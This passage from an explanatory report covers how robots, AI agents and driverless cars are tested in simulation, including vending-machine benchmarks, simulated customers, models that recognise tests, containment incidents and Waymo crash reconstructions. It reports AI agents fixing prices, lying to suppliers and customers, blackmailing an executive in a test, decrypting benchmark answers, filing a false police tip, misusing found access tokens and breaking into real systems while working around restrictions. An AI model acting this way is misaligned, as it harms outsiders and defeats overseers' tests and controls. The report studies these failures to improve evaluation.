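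This partial credit improves the ranking. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation with the leaderboard fell from 0.989 to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.944 with partial credit and 0.876 without. All four correlations are high, but some of RoboWorld's agreement with the leaderboard comes from the scoring scale. The scale also makes the scores hard to interpret except as a ranking, since a policy could average 3 without ever finishing a task.

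In a check of about 100 runs, GPT-4o's scores were about one point higher on average than people's, and it sometimes gave a 4 or 5 when almost nothing in the scene had moved. This bias distorts the ranking only if it is larger for some policies, such as those that do very little, than for others.

Ma and colleagues trained a judge specifically for their benchmark and describe its agreement with people as near-perfect. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8 percent of the time and was within one level 99.2 percent of the time. But a judge can be within one level and still be wrong about whether the model predicted the outcome correctly. On their scale from 0 to 3, a video with the right outcome but poor images scores 2, and one with the wrong outcome but good images scores 1.

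General AI judges did worse at assessing physics. Ma and colleagues had one rate the realism of contact, friction and force in each competition entry. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with how well the entry reproduced real outcomes, so they were useless for choosing a model. Two automatic measures of visual stability had even lower correlations, −0.45 and −0.42, because a video in which nothing moves gets an excellent score.

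None of these scales measures harm. Under RoboWorld's rules, a robot that knocks a person's hand aside and then puts the cup in the right place earns a 5. The judge might not see the collision, because a contact lasting a third of a second can fall between two frames a second apart. Short tests can also miss delayed harm. If a robot leaves a knife on the edge of a table and the knife falls half a minute later, an eight-second Veo test will end with a success.

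### Why a correlation of 0.98 says little about rare harm

The correlations measure how well a model predicts success at ordinary tasks, so a rare harm hardly affects them. Suppose a world model predicts that six policies will succeed in 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of runs. These predictions are exactly right, except that the fourth policy crushes somebody's finger in one run in 200, and the model counts those runs as successes. The policy's true success rate is therefore 49.5 percent instead of 50. The correlation between predicted and true rates is still above 0.999, although the model misses the most important fact about that policy.

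Hundreds of real runs can't establish that a robot is safe either. Tu and colleagues recorded whether each task succeeded, not whether anything harmful happened. If none of their 540 real sessions had caused harm, the upper limit on the rate of harmful events by the 3/n rule would be 3/540, or one in 180 runs (about 0.6 percent). A robot that carries out 200 tasks a day could cause about one harmful event a day and still be consistent with this record. This limit is for the six policies combined. Each policy had only 90 sessions, so the limit for any one of them would be 3.3 percent.

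Generated runs are much cheaper than real sessions. At RoboWorld's speed, a thousand GPUs could produce 30 million runs in about a month. If none included a harmful event, the upper limit on the rate of such events would be one in ten million generated runs. If the world model produced only half of the harmful events that would occur in reality, the limit for real robots would double to one in five million. But generated runs, like simulated miles, provide no evidence about hazards the model omits. If the model never produced a grip that looks gentle but breaks a finger, the upper limit for broken fingers would still be the 0.6 percent from the real sessions.

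## Simulated settings for testing AI agents

A test of an AI agent that works through software can run the same file system an office uses, so a file the agent deletes can disappear exactly as it would there. The tester doesn't have to simulate a gripper or estimate friction, as with a robot, but does have to invent what the files contain, who asks for what, and what follows from a bad decision. Instead of a physics engine, the test has rules that update accounts, stock or records after every action, and often a second language model that plays the people the agent deals with.

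Developers use four main kinds of setting:

- *A scripted business.* A program keeps the accounts and calculates how customers and suppliers respond to the agent's decisions.
- *Software tools with invented data.* The agent gets a working mailbox, calendar or database filled with made-up records.
- *Simulated customers.* Another model receives a character and a problem, and writes to the agent.
- *A generated 3D world.* A world model generates what the agent sees as it moves about.

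For AI agents, the reality gap is mostly in how people behave and what consequences follow. A simulated mailbox may be much tidier than a real one, a simulated customer may be more patient, and lying to a simulated supplier never leads to a lawsuit.

Of the simulated settings for AI agents, generated worlds are the most similar to the video models used to test robots. Google DeepMind has tested its SIMA agents, which follow instructions in video games, in worlds made by Genie 3, the model on which Waymo built its driving simulator. Genie 3 receives the agent's movements but not its goal, so it can't change the scene to match the instruction, as some robot video models do. When DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025, it reported that the agent could orient itself and follow instructions in worlds it had never seen. This is evidence that the agent can handle unfamiliar scenery. But a generated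 world doesn't copy a real place, so nobody can check the result by repeating the run there. Results from a simulated shop are easier to check because somebody can open a real shop and compare.

### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the original version, which Backlund and Petersson described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), a formula calculates each day's sales. In simplified form it is

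sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × relative price difference) × (day, season, weather and variety).

The simulated customers respond to price by buying more or less, and they never haggle. If ten cans a day sell at the usual price of $2 and the price elasticity is −1.5, raising the price by 20 percent to $2.40 reduces sales by 30 percent, to seven cans.

The test mainly measured whether a model could stay coherent over a very long task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI developer Anthropic, turned $500 into an average net worth of about $2,200, while the one person who tried the task reached $844. But every model had some runs that went wrong. In one, Claude decided to close the business, found that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

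The current version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year, and the score is the average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. It includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, partly because Andon Labs had encountered such problems with real vending machines. Scores have risen quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 just over $8,000. The Russian edition of Inc. reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026.

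### The real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs then set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to see how the simulated results would translate to the physical world. The first shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products. It could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on the chat service Slack.

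Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by Claude that lost money. Staff talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point Claude claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Other real machines did little better. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from the company's staff. One agent announced a "happy hour" and sold $50 credits for $1 each. A customer bought a thousand, which gave him $50,000 to spend for $1,000. The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent eventually cancelled the happy-hour orders after a customer questioned the finances and it asked Andon Labs for guidance.

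In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent better tools, including a customer database and a way to always see what each item had cost. Anthropic also made the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which was among the most useful changes. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

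Staff could still lead the agents into serious mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The shopkeeper also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over a machine, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

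### What each test missed

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Real machines |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Simulated | Office staff who haggle and play tricks |
| Suppliers | Simulated, some dishonest | Real companies, with a person checking purchases |
| Human help | None | Restocking, advice and occasional rescue |
| Financial result | $500 grew to an average of $11,182 (July 2026) | Losses at first, then mostly profitable weeks (December 2025) |
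| Typical failures | Price fixing, broken agreements, lies to suppliers | Needless discounts, invented facts, unlawful offers |

The failures differ partly because each setting gave the agent different opportunities. An agent running a machine in an office lunchroom has no rival to fix prices with. In the competitive version of the benchmark, several agents run machines on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes them emailing each other under pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one.

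Claude was too generous in the real offices, but later versions were ruthless in the simulation, where Opus 5 deliberately ignored customers who were entitled to refunds. The simulation may not be the cause, because the models were also a generation or more apart and had different instructions and customers. The models in the July competition also knew that they were in a simulation and may have treated it as a game. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thinks this is no reason to dismiss the results, because nobody has shown that current models reliably distinguish a game from real life.

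Some weaknesses appeared in both settings. In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and paid one that had already gone out of business. This is much the same mistake as believing a colleague's unsupported claim that a whole department has voted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the closest case to a matched test because it took the benchmark and also ran the real shop. Google's published results for Gemini 3 list an average balance of $3,839 for Sonnet 4.5 in Vending-Bench 2. From that result alone, a tester would have rightly expected the model to find suppliers, set sensible prices and make a profit. The result gave no indication of the problem with onion futures, because the simulation included nobody who would bring them up.

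The real shops are also an imperfect reference. Andon Labs reports that people try to trick the agents several times a day at each location, and acknowledges that this makes the test less realistic. An agent in an ordinary office would probably face fewer tricks, so results from these shops may understate how well it would do there. Staff and friendly customers also often reminded the agents to make a profit, which would overstate how well an agent would do unsupervised.

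These results can't show whether Vending-Bench ranks models correctly. Testing that would require several models to run comparable shops for the same period under the same instructions, with enough shops to average out differences in how much each office spends. The benchmark's developers describe its evidence on misconduct as individual observations, not a sound basis for comparing how trustworthy models are. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations with Claude Fable 5. Even if the simulation were perfect, 9 out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from about 43 to 95 percent.

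The real project has grown into AI-run stores and cafés, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Walk-in customers should be a better sample of the public than the staff of AI companies, most of whom know what kind of system they are talking to.

### Customers played by another model

In many tests, an AI agent has to converse with a user, and hiring people for thousands of conversations is expensive. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues had a language model play a customer who wants, for example, to exchange a pair of shoes. The agent being tested has to follow the shop's rules and update the shop's database. A program then compares the database with the correct final state.

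The benchmark also measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all eight attempts only 43 percent of the time. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks on all eight attempts.

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers with people. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in the retail tasks. Changing only the model that simulated the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents. Compared with the human participants, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately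 difficult ones. They were also poorer stand-ins for some groups, particularly speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran 165 tasks with 451 people and compared 31 models playing the customer. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too similar to one another, and rarely frustrated or vague, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

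The two studies agree that simulated customers distort the results but differ on the direction. Seshadri and colleagues found that the direction depends on the difficulty of the task. The error probably doesn't cancel out when agents are ranked, because it can differ from one agent to another. Suppose agent A asks customers for any detail it needs and agent B guesses. A simulated customer who volunteers the order number, shoe size and reason for the return in the first message removes most of A's advantage.

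The human participants were also pretending to want an exchange, since they had volunteered for a study, whereas a real customer has lost money and may be distracted while typing.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike the navigation robots that exploited a flaw in the Habitat simulator by sliding along its walls, a language model can notice signs that it is in a simulation. An implausible company name, a mailbox whose eleven messages all concern one scandal, or a password left in a convenient place may suggest that the situation is staged. If the model then behaves better than it would in a real office, the test will overstate how well it behaves, however accurate the simulated office is.

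In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, meaning an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and people recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

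Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not how often it raises the possibility unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated auditor, according to the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in September 2025.

The true share may be higher, because a model's suspicion may not appear in its responses. TechRadar reports that when Anthropic examined the internal workings of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of concealment and strategic manipulation that did not always show in the model's responses. Testers who count only explicit remarks would miss suspicion hidden in the same way.

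*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published difference in behaviour between situations an agent considers real and those it considers tests. In one scenario, an agent at an invented company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test.

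That comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. A model already inclined to blackmail may be more likely to convince itself that the situation is real, or the two kinds of run may have differed in other ways. The Sonnet 4.5 system card has more direct evidence. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a fake situation, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

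A simple formula shows how this distorts a result. If a model recognises a share r of the tests, and misbehaves at rate b₁ when it does and b₂ when it doesn't, then

measured rate = r·b₁ + (1 − r)·b₂,

while the rate in real use is close to b₂. Suppose two models both misbehave in 10 percent of situations they take to be real and 1 percent of those they take to be tests. Model A recognises 20 percent of the tests and model B recognises 80 percent. Their measured rates are then 8.2 and 2.8 percent, so B looks nearly three times as safe, although the two would behave identically in use. Recognition can therefore spoil a ranking claim as well as a rate claim, and it favours the model that is better at spotting tests.

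A model that recognizes a test can also look up the answers instead of doing the task. BrowseComp is a public benchmark of questions about facts that are hard to find online. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a question was oddly specific, worked out which benchmark it came from, located the encrypted answers and decrypted them. Anthropic found only two such cases among 1,266 questions, so the effect on the overall score was tiny. But both would have counted as successful research if nobody had read the transcripts.

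### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make a test hard to recognise is to start from something that was not a test. OpenAI described such a method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). It works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers take real ChatGPT conversations and remove details that identify the user.
2. They delete the old model's last reply.
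3. The new model writes a reply to the same conversation.
4. Another model checks the reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception.

OpenAI found that its models showed much less awareness of being tested in these conversations than in purpose-built tests. The method also reveals faults that a test designer might not think of. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had looked something up, whereas a designer testing for deception is more likely to write a scene about fraud.

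Real conversations also show how often a situation arises, which a staged test does not. If half of all blackmail scenarios end in blackmail, the rate in ordinary use still depends on how often such scenarios occur. Staged cut-ins on a road have the same limitation. For its GPT-5 launch, OpenAI measured deception on conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic and reported it in 4.8 percent of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1 percent from GPT-5 with reasoning. These rates describe ordinary use, provided that the model checking the responses is accurate.

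Replaying recorded conversations with a new model is an open-loop test. The user's earlier messages were replies to the old model, and the test doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new one. This matters little for a single answer but a great deal for an agent that takes 200 steps, because once the agent acts differently from the old model, the rest of the recording is useless. The tester then needs a sandbox or another model to supply the result of each action, which can reintroduce the clues that make a test recognisable.

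Past conversations also come from people using an older model, so they contain few of the tasks that users will attempt only with a more capable one. The samples are also small for measuring rare harms. By the 3/n rule, 100,000 replies without a serious incident leave an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the incident rate. For a service with a billion conversations a week, a rate that high would mean 30,000 incidents a week.

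### Realism and containment

A tester can avoid most of these problems by letting the agent work on the real internet, but then its mistakes can have real consequences. In a report of 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that most of these cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

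In the Philadelphia case, an ordinary test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a form for tips, so Claude filled it in and claimed to remember somebody who matched the description. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam.

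A copy of the site would have kept the false tip away from the police and revealed the same fault. Other cases would have been harder to reproduce. When Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken, it tried to use a government property map but couldn't click on the page as a person would. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how it found access tokens and used them to request the data directly from the map's server. A tester building an imitation of the map would probably not have thought to include accessible tokens, so the agent could not have misused them.

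After these discoveries, Anthropic heavily restricted what its models can do with some of their internet access tools, Engadget reports. It has dropped some public evaluations, moved others to offline versions and rebuilt others so that their tasks don't reach live websites. This is sensible, since the Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in a test. However, like replayed traffic, a stored webpage looks authentic but doesn't respond to actions that the recording doesn't cover. Anthropic will learn less about how its agents treat live websites until it has good substitutes.

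Containment can also fail while the agent still believes it is contained. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

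A fourth incident, from January 2026, shows how firmly a model can hold this belief. Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, tried eight times to end the task, and then broke into someone else's computer. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1 percent of its blocks of reasoning. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, the model answered 79 percent of the time that the computer had been built for the exercise, and otherwise that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise.

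These incidents show that an agent can cause real damage while it believes that nothing is at stake, so a test that depends on that belief needs reliable isolation from real systems. They are poor evidence of how often Claude would attack a company it knew to be real, because it had been told that no real companies were within reach. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is not a useful rate either, since the agent presumably had no accidental route to the internet in most of those transcripts. A useful rate would count only the much smaller number of runs in which it did.

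Anthropic has since added a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders but stops the rollout at its most informative point, so the tester can count the attempts but can't learn whether the agent would have turned back at the login page.

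## Crash reconstruction and what-if simulation

A real crash happens only once, so it can't provide the two runs of the same scenario that a matched test needs. To estimate how driving software would have handled the crash, engineers use *what-if simulation*, replaying a real event with one thing changed, such as who was driving. Nobody can observe the changed version in reality, so the accuracy of the result depends on the assumptions in the replay.

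Waymo's 2021 study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, describes the method in unusual detail. Its results are now outdated as evidence about Waymo's cars, since it tested software from February 2021 on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph.

### Rebuilding a crash

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They obtained records for 92 of the crashes, including police reports, scene diagrams, photographs and witness statements. Some files also had surveillance footage or data from a car's event recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking just before an impact.

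An outside engineering firm used these records to work out where everyone was and how fast they were moving before the impact, without knowing that the client was Waymo or what the work was for. The researchers then placed the moving vehicles and people in a 3D map that a Waymo test car had recorded. They left out one crash because the road had changed, and they replaced only drivers of ordinary cars on roads that Waymo's service could use. This left 91 drivers in 72 crashes.

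Police records contain little about the rest of the traffic, so the rebuilt roads were mostly empty apart from the people who crashed. If a van had hidden a turning car from the real driver, the van would probably be missing from the simulation, and the software would detect the danger earlier than it could have on the real road. A driverless car's log is a much better source because it contains what the sensors recorded of everyone nearby, but it exists only if such a car was at the scene.

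### Replacing the driver

Suppose the original driver was doing 20 mph over the limit when another car ran a stop sign. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so from the same starting point it would reach the junction later, and the two cars might miss each other. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing to recreate the conflict:

1. They extended both original paths as if neither driver had tried to avoid the crash, and found where the paths met.
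2. They let the software drive the route with nobody in its way, and shifted its timing so that it would reach the meeting point together with the other car.
3. They started the software far enough back that the other car was out of sensor range, put the other car back in, and let the software respond.

They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

The other road user never reacts in these simulations, even if the real person braked. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because people often try to avoid a crash. Their reasoning is sound for most crashes, but a reaction can make things worse. In one head-on case, the software braked so that a car drifting out of the oncoming lane passed in front of it. If the other driver had noticed and steered back, the cars could still have collided.

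The assumption also covers what happened before the emergency. A driver waiting to turn left might have picked a different gap in the traffic if the approaching car had not been speeding. Some of the rebuilt conflicts would then never have arisen.

Newer studies differ in how they model the other driver. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle still follows a fixed path. CrashSim, the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), generates drivers who form an intention, notice the risk and make an emergency response before they collide. Like real drivers, they brake harder as a crash approaches, while drivers from two earlier systems mostly accelerate into the test car. This behavior makes the generated crashes more typical, but CrashSim can't show how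 one particular driver would have reacted.

### From impact speed to injury risk

If the simulated cars still collide, the next step is to calculate *delta-v*, the sudden change in each car's speed. When two cars meet head-on and don't bounce apart, the first car's delta-v is

Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂/(m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Two equal cars that meet at 30 mph each have a closing speed of 60 mph and a delta-v of 30 mph. Statistical models based on past crashes then convert the delta-v and the direction of the force into a probability of serious injury. This probability is higher for a blow from the side than for an equal one from the front. For pedestrians and cyclists, the models use the impact speed.

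In four of the Chandler crashes, the software hit the other vehicle but at a lower speed than the original driver. The other vehicle had turned left across its path each time:

| Turning vehicle | Original driver: impact speed and risk of serious injury | Waymo software: impact speed and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 43 mph, 48% | 35 mph, 37% |
| Car | 51 mph, 29% | 29 mph, 12% |
| Car | 39 mph, 11% | 13 mph, 0.7% |
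| Car | 42 mph, 29% | 24 mph, 13% |

The risks add up to 1.17 for the original drivers and 0.63 for the software, a reduction of 46 percent. But the models give an average over many similar crashes, while these four are in the study because somebody died in each, including the one with a calculated risk of 11 percent. A frail victim might also have died at the lower speed, so the reduction doesn't mean that 46 percent of these people would have lived.

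### Results by role

Scanlon and colleagues separated the driver who made the first unexpected move (the initiator) from the driver who had to react to it (the responder):

| Simulated outcome | Software replaces the initiator | Software replaces the responder |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoided | 52 | 32 |
| Less severe crash | 0 | 4 |
| Same crash | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 39 |

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks. The original drivers had run red lights, drifted off the road or turned into gaps that were too small. A car designed to stop at red lights will avoid crashes caused by running them. Records of human crashes also contain no mistakes that only software makes, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge.

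The responder results are more informative. The software avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without hard braking or steering, for example by slowing early. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

Even so, the original drivers are a low standard. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet a car turning across their path, and the ten who are looking at their phones crash. An average driver in their place would avoid most of those crashes too. Doing better than the people who crashed is therefore weak evidence of doing better than people in general.

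### An always-attentive driver

In 2022 Waymo compared its software with a stronger driver model. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues introduced NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), which models a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. They say that no driver is this consistent in reality.

People respond faster when a conflict escalates quickly, so a fixed reaction time models them poorly. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that there is also often no clear moment at which to start timing the response. NIEON starts at the onset of surprise, when events first depart from what the driver expected. Analysts mark this moment and the moment when surprising evidence stops building up. A statistical model fitted to recorded human driving converts the interval between them into a response time.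 NIEON then brakes, reaching its maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.28 seconds, and it can also swerve.

The comparison used the 16 Chandler cases in which Waymo's software had needed an emergency manoeuvre. The software avoided 12 crashes and reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93 percent, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84 percent. Two crashes are a small difference, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. In three of those six, NIEON had not begun to brake or steer by the time of impact.

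NIEON sets a high standard for reactions but not for caution, because it starts each conflict with the Waymo car's speed and position. If the software approaches a blind corner too fast, NIEON starts at the same excessive speed. In one Chandler crash, NIEON had a higher injury risk than the original human driver, who had been driving slightly slower than the software.

The same feature can hide a change for the worse. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a software release that slowed down where the previous one had driven past, which led to more simulated collisions. The increase relative to the reference model was only one collision, because the new behaviour also changed when the model began its own evasive manoeuvre.

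Other models of careful drivers have had trouble matching real drivers. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman examined the models in a United Nations regulation and concluded that they need substantial improvement, partly because they don't reflect how urgent a situation is. NIEON does allow for urgency, but it would still be useful to test it as Olleja and colleagues recommend, by running it on recorded near-crashes where the real driver's response is known. A newer model, described in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), also accumulates surprise over time, and it covers the choice of manoeuvre as well as its timing.

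### Collisions that a safety driver prevented

What-if simulation also fills a gap in road-test records. When a safety driver takes over to prevent a crash, the record shows no crash, even though the software might have caused one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo counted such events over 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, almost all of it in 2019.

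For each takeover, Waymo continued the drive in simulation with the software version that had been in the car. Waymo counted no collision if the simulated car's path never overlapped with another road user's recorded path. If the paths did overlap, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how humans avoid collisions. This avoids many of the false rear-end collisions that occur in replayed traffic when the simulated car slows down and the car behind keeps to its recorded path.

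More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Waymo reported 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag, five were simulated, so counting only actual contacts would have missed most of the serious ones.

The model of the other driver always responds the same way to a given situation, although people vary. Suppose a following driver has to brake within 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision, and a fifth of drivers would take longer. If the model brakes after 1.2 seconds, 100 such takeovers produce no simulated collisions, although about 20 would have ended in one. With a response time of 1.6 seconds, the simulation would produce 100 collisions.

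Waymo's procedure can also miss collisions, because the human model can only remove collisions found in the first replay. If a safety driver brakes suddenly and a nearby driver brakes in response, the replay keeps the second driver's braking, even though the software might not have prompted it. Some results depend on the analysts' judgement. In one case, the simulated Waymo stops for a car coming the wrong way down its lane. The car still hits it at 29 mph, because the analysts assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

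What-if simulations are useful for finding gaps in a test programme. Waymo's collision avoidance study found that 106 of 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers were of a kind missing from the company's scenario database, and the company added scenarios to cover them.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street between it and the large SUV in front of it.

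Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company's model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its software.

A rough calculation shows where such a difference can come from. Under constant braking,

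(impact speed)² = (approach speed)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance.

With NIEON's maximum deceleration, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3.0 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.1 metres. At 17 mph, a car covers the 1.9-metre difference in a quarter of a second. Waymo's claim therefore means that its car braked about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have.

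The approach speed matters at least as much. If the human driver would have needed one second to start braking, and the software 0.75 seconds, the results for different approach speeds are:

| Approach speed | Brakes after 1 second | Brakes after 0.75 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at 8 mph | Stops in time |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

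The one-second response time is an assumption, because Waymo has not published the one its model used for this crash. But with any similar response time, a human who had approached at 12 mph would not have reached the girl's path.

Waymo's comparison begins when the child becomes visible, so it leaves out whether the car should already have been going slower. This is the main objection of Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* argues that the right comparison is with a careful, competent driver who slows down at school drop-off time because children may run out. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that he also suggested a careful driver might have taken another route.

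The definition of surprise raises a related problem, because a driver who expects children to appear between the cars will be less surprised when one does, and would presumably brake sooner than a model fitted to ordinary traffic.

Nobody outside Waymo could check the 14 mph estimate from what the company released. The Robot Report noted that the estimate was hard to verify without video, and Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share the footage. The footage could show what the girl was doing before she emerged. Waymo mentions that the model was peer-reviewed, but that doesn't establish whether the company applied it correctly to this crash.

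Waymo's account covers how quickly the car reacted but not whether it should have approached more slowly. In the company's favour, the car was going 17 mph, well below the limit. The NTSB found that it was in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The agency did not say in its findings whether the software had chosen that speed because of the school or was still accelerating after the turn.

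NHTSA is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters for Koopman's argument because a double-parked car outside a school is a stronger hint than a queue that a child is about to get out. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary findings.

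### Outcomes that nobody observed

World models add another way to ask what would have happened. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, show that these models usually answer a different question. Suppose a red car pulled out of a side street during a recorded drive, and engineers want to know what would have happened if their own car had accelerated. They normally give the model the video up to the decision, H, and the new action, a′. The model then generates a future from

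p(Y | H, a′),

where Y is the video that follows. The red car appears only after the decision, so the model doesn't know about it and may generate an empty street. A true what-if answer also has to use F⁺, the recording of what happened next:

p(Y with action a′ | H, F⁺).

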